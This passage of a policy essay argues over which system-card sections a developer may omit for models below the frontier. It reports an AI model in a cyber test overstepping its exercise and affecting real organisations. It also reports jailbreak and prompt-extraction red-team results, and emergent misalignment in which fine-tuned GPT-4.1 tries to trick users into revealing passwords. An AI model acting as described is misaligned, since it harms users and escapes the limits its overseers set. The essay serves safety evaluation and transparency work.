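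Anthropic already works roughly this way. The misalignment part of its report runs to about 60 pages before the appendix, and about one of those pages covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In its February report, Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated AI research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", in METR's (2026) summary.

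A stronger model can also do more damage when it behaves badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A weaker model with the same tendencies would presumably not have got as far.

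Jurkovic and colleagues described their METR review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

A more basic problem for frontier-based exemptions is that METR judged an absolute level of capability, whereas "below the frontier" is a relative position. A model that trails the leaders in 2028 may be far more capable than anything METR considered, and once the strongest models are dangerous, being slightly weaker gives little assurance of safety. The margin of safety may already be shrinking. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, that catastrophic risk from the models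 of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### GPT-4.5's biology results

GPT-4.5 was below OpenAI's frontier, but OpenAI still rated it Medium for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI considered the danger limited because the experts the model could help already know a great deal, but said its ability to help them might be an early sign of what was coming. Although GPT-4.5 trailed on most tests, it scored 56% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, above the human average of 40% and similar to all of OpenAI's models after o1.

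Another biology test shows why capability and behaviour are hard to separate completely. OpenAI asked GPT-4.5 long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Before OpenAI applied its safeguards, the model scored 59% on one stage, between 19% and 28% on three others, and zero on the last. The safeguarded version scored zero on all five because it refused to answer.

The safeguarded model's scores were zero because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge. Someone who got around the refusals could recover at least some of what the model knew. Jailbreak resistance is a matter of behaviour, but a severe-risk rating that takes safeguards into account depends partly on it.

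### GPT-4.5's jailbreak results

StrongReject counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against each harmful request, a metric OpenAI calls goodness@0.1. With 30 techniques, only the three most effective against that request would count. The score therefore approximates how a model performs against an attacker who already knows which techniques work.

| Test (higher is safer) | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
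|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Difficult requests for risky advice | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Following the business's instructions over the user's | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Maths tutor told not to reveal the answer | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Keeping a password secret | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The more capable o1 did much better than GPT-4.5 on StrongReject. The argument that a tested model covers its weaker relatives breaks down here, because anyone who had estimated GPT-4.5's resistance from o1's results would have been badly wrong. (GPT-4.1's 0.23 was worse still.)

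GPT-4.5 looks much better on other tests. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) reports that the AI governance company Holistic AI tried 37 jailbreak prompts on it and that it resisted 36 (97.3%). That is close to OpenAI's own result for jailbreaks written by people. A model can resist nearly every prompt in a fixed list and still do badly against the techniques best suited to each request, so a card should include both kinds of test.

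One possible reason for o1's lead is that it works through a problem before answering. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found something similar when it compared 15 later models. With reasoning turned on in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was almost 45 percentage points lower. Across all 15 models, that rate ranged from about 8% to 88%. Gemini 3 Pro is very capable, but attacks on it had a success rate more than 54 points higher over several messages than with a single one, which suggests that capability doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

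A model's size is no better a guide to how much it has to disclose. In its *GPT-4.1 Assessment*, the security company Protect AI scanned the GPT-4.1 family and gave the highest risk score to the mini version, which free ChatGPT users later got.

### SplxAI's financial adviser

Some of the best-known evidence about GPT-4.1 comes from SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), published eight days after the launch. SplxAI built a chatbot to advise wealthy clients on investments and told it to stay on topic, avoid mentioning competitors and answer only in English. SplxAI also put an administrator login and a payment token in the chatbot's instructions to see whether it would reveal them.

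SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 11 categories, including phishing, profanity and leaks of confidential data. It concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's purpose, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o.

SplxAI's explanation was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, not that the model lacked ability. Following instructions literally is useful when a business can spell out what it wants, but nobody can list everything a chatbot should not do. GPT-4o was better at inferring the unwritten prohibitions.

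There are good reasons to discount the result somewhat. SplxAI sells this kind of testing and has not published the full list of cases, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. It also wrote the chatbot's original instructions for GPT-4o. When it rewrote them from scratch for GPT-4.1, that model rejected most of the attacks, but SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with the new instructions. CyberScoop reported that the rewrite took four to five hours.

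Even the headline figure is a little inconsistent. SplxAI wrote in its summary that changing the model but not the instructions more than doubled the failures, and that lightly editing the instructions as OpenAI advised tripled the failures. Later in the report, it gave the threefold figure for the unchanged instructions.

Many of the failures also sound harmless. SplxAI's examples include answering trivia questions and converting units, which a bank might not want to pay for but which pose little danger.

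Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that SplxAI was similarly alarmed by GPT-5 later that year, calling its default safety "shockingly low". GPT-5 had a full system card. Perhaps new models tend to do badly on tests built around older ones, or perhaps few models would satisfy SplxAI. Either way, frontier models can also do poorly on this sort of test.

A business that swapped GPT-4o for GPT-4.1 and kept its old instructions could end up with a less reliable chatbot. OpenAI explained in a later prompting guide that the new model needed more explicit instructions, but SplxAI says the launch announcement did not mention this. A short system card would have been an obvious place for the warning.

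### GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code

Customers can also fine-tune GPT-4.1 on their own data. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws can make it give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, most clearly in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. The effect did not appear when they trained the models on secure code, or on the same kind of flawed code presented as educational material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Owain Evans, one of the researchers, then found it in GPT-4.1. AI News reported that the model might try to trick users into revealing their passwords when trained on insecure code, but not when trained on secure code.

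Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured the size of the change. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four models with the same training settings, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. They then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
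|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

GPT-4.1 lost about 51 points, twice as many as GPT-4o. Yet none of the four models showed a detectable loss of accuracy on a sample of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Training badly damaged the models' behaviour but left their knowledge roughly intact, so capability scores would not have revealed the damage.

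This is evidence about how fragile GPT-4.1 is under further training, not about GPT-4.1 as OpenAI sold it. Before fine-tuning, its alignment score was almost identical to GPT-4o's. Few businesses would train a model on flawed code on purpose, although a careless one might do something similar by accident. In experiments on GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, and a company could easily miss subtle mistakes in its data.

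The problem can also be hard to detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with examples of good behaviour. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved more when the prompt was related to coding, and more often as the share of insecure code rose. In a parallel experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture.

Good behaviour at launch may not offer much protection either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests on open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), even after controlling for size, though this may just mean they were more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

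A system card for GPT-4.1 would probably not have revealed what these studies found, since OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 included no comparable test. The studies support testing how a model can behave after customers modify it more than they support publishing the usual card.

### Wide use and the shorter report

Dominik Jurinčić argues that OpenAI should have considered how many businesses would adopt GPT-4.1. This argument is strongest for everyday failures. If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000, it will give ten a day at 100,000 daily conversations and 10,000 a day at 100 million. A cheap model that is widely used can therefore do more of this harm than a better-known model with a higher failure rate.

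The argument is weaker for severe risks. One determined person with access is enough to misuse a model for a biological weapon, and a million more people asking for cooking recipes barely adds to that risk. Wide use is a good reason to report on a model's behaviour, but a much weaker reason to repeat every test of dangerous capabilities.

A developer can fairly reply that a shorter report would do, and the GPT-4.5 card gives a rough idea of how much shorter. OpenAI used fewer than five pages for its own red-teaming and tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias and conflicting instructions, and at least 18 for the Preparedness tests. If a stronger model's card already covered most of the Preparedness tests, OpenAI could leave out most of the document and keep the part that a business changing models most needs.

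A short report seems the right compromise for a model below the frontier, as long as it comes out with the model. The scores for GPT-4.1 came out a month after the model did.

Nobody knows on launch day how popular a model will be. But if its developer intends it to replace a popular model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, that is reason enough to publish a comparison of the two models' behaviour.

### What a developer can reasonably leave out

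| Part of a system card | Can a stronger model's card stand in for it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as biology and hacking | Mostly | The stronger model sets an upper limit if it leads on that particular danger |
| Outside tests of those capabilities | Usually | The same upper limit applies |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | No | GPT-4.5 did far worse than o1 on StrongReject |
| False statements, bias and conflicting instructions | No | Training can improve or worsen them at any level of capability |
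| Misalignment | Partly | Limited capability limits the damage, not how often the model misbehaves |
| Safeguards and who has access | No | The developer may apply different ones to each product |

The first row is qualified with "mostly" because a developer still has to run enough quick tests to confirm that the new model is weaker on each danger. It should publish the results, because otherwise readers have to take the comparison on trust, as they did with GPT-4.1 and o3.

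Safety documentation needs a separate entry for safeguards, even when the underlying model is unchanged. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Capability tests could not have revealed the missing filters, no matter how strong or weak the model was.
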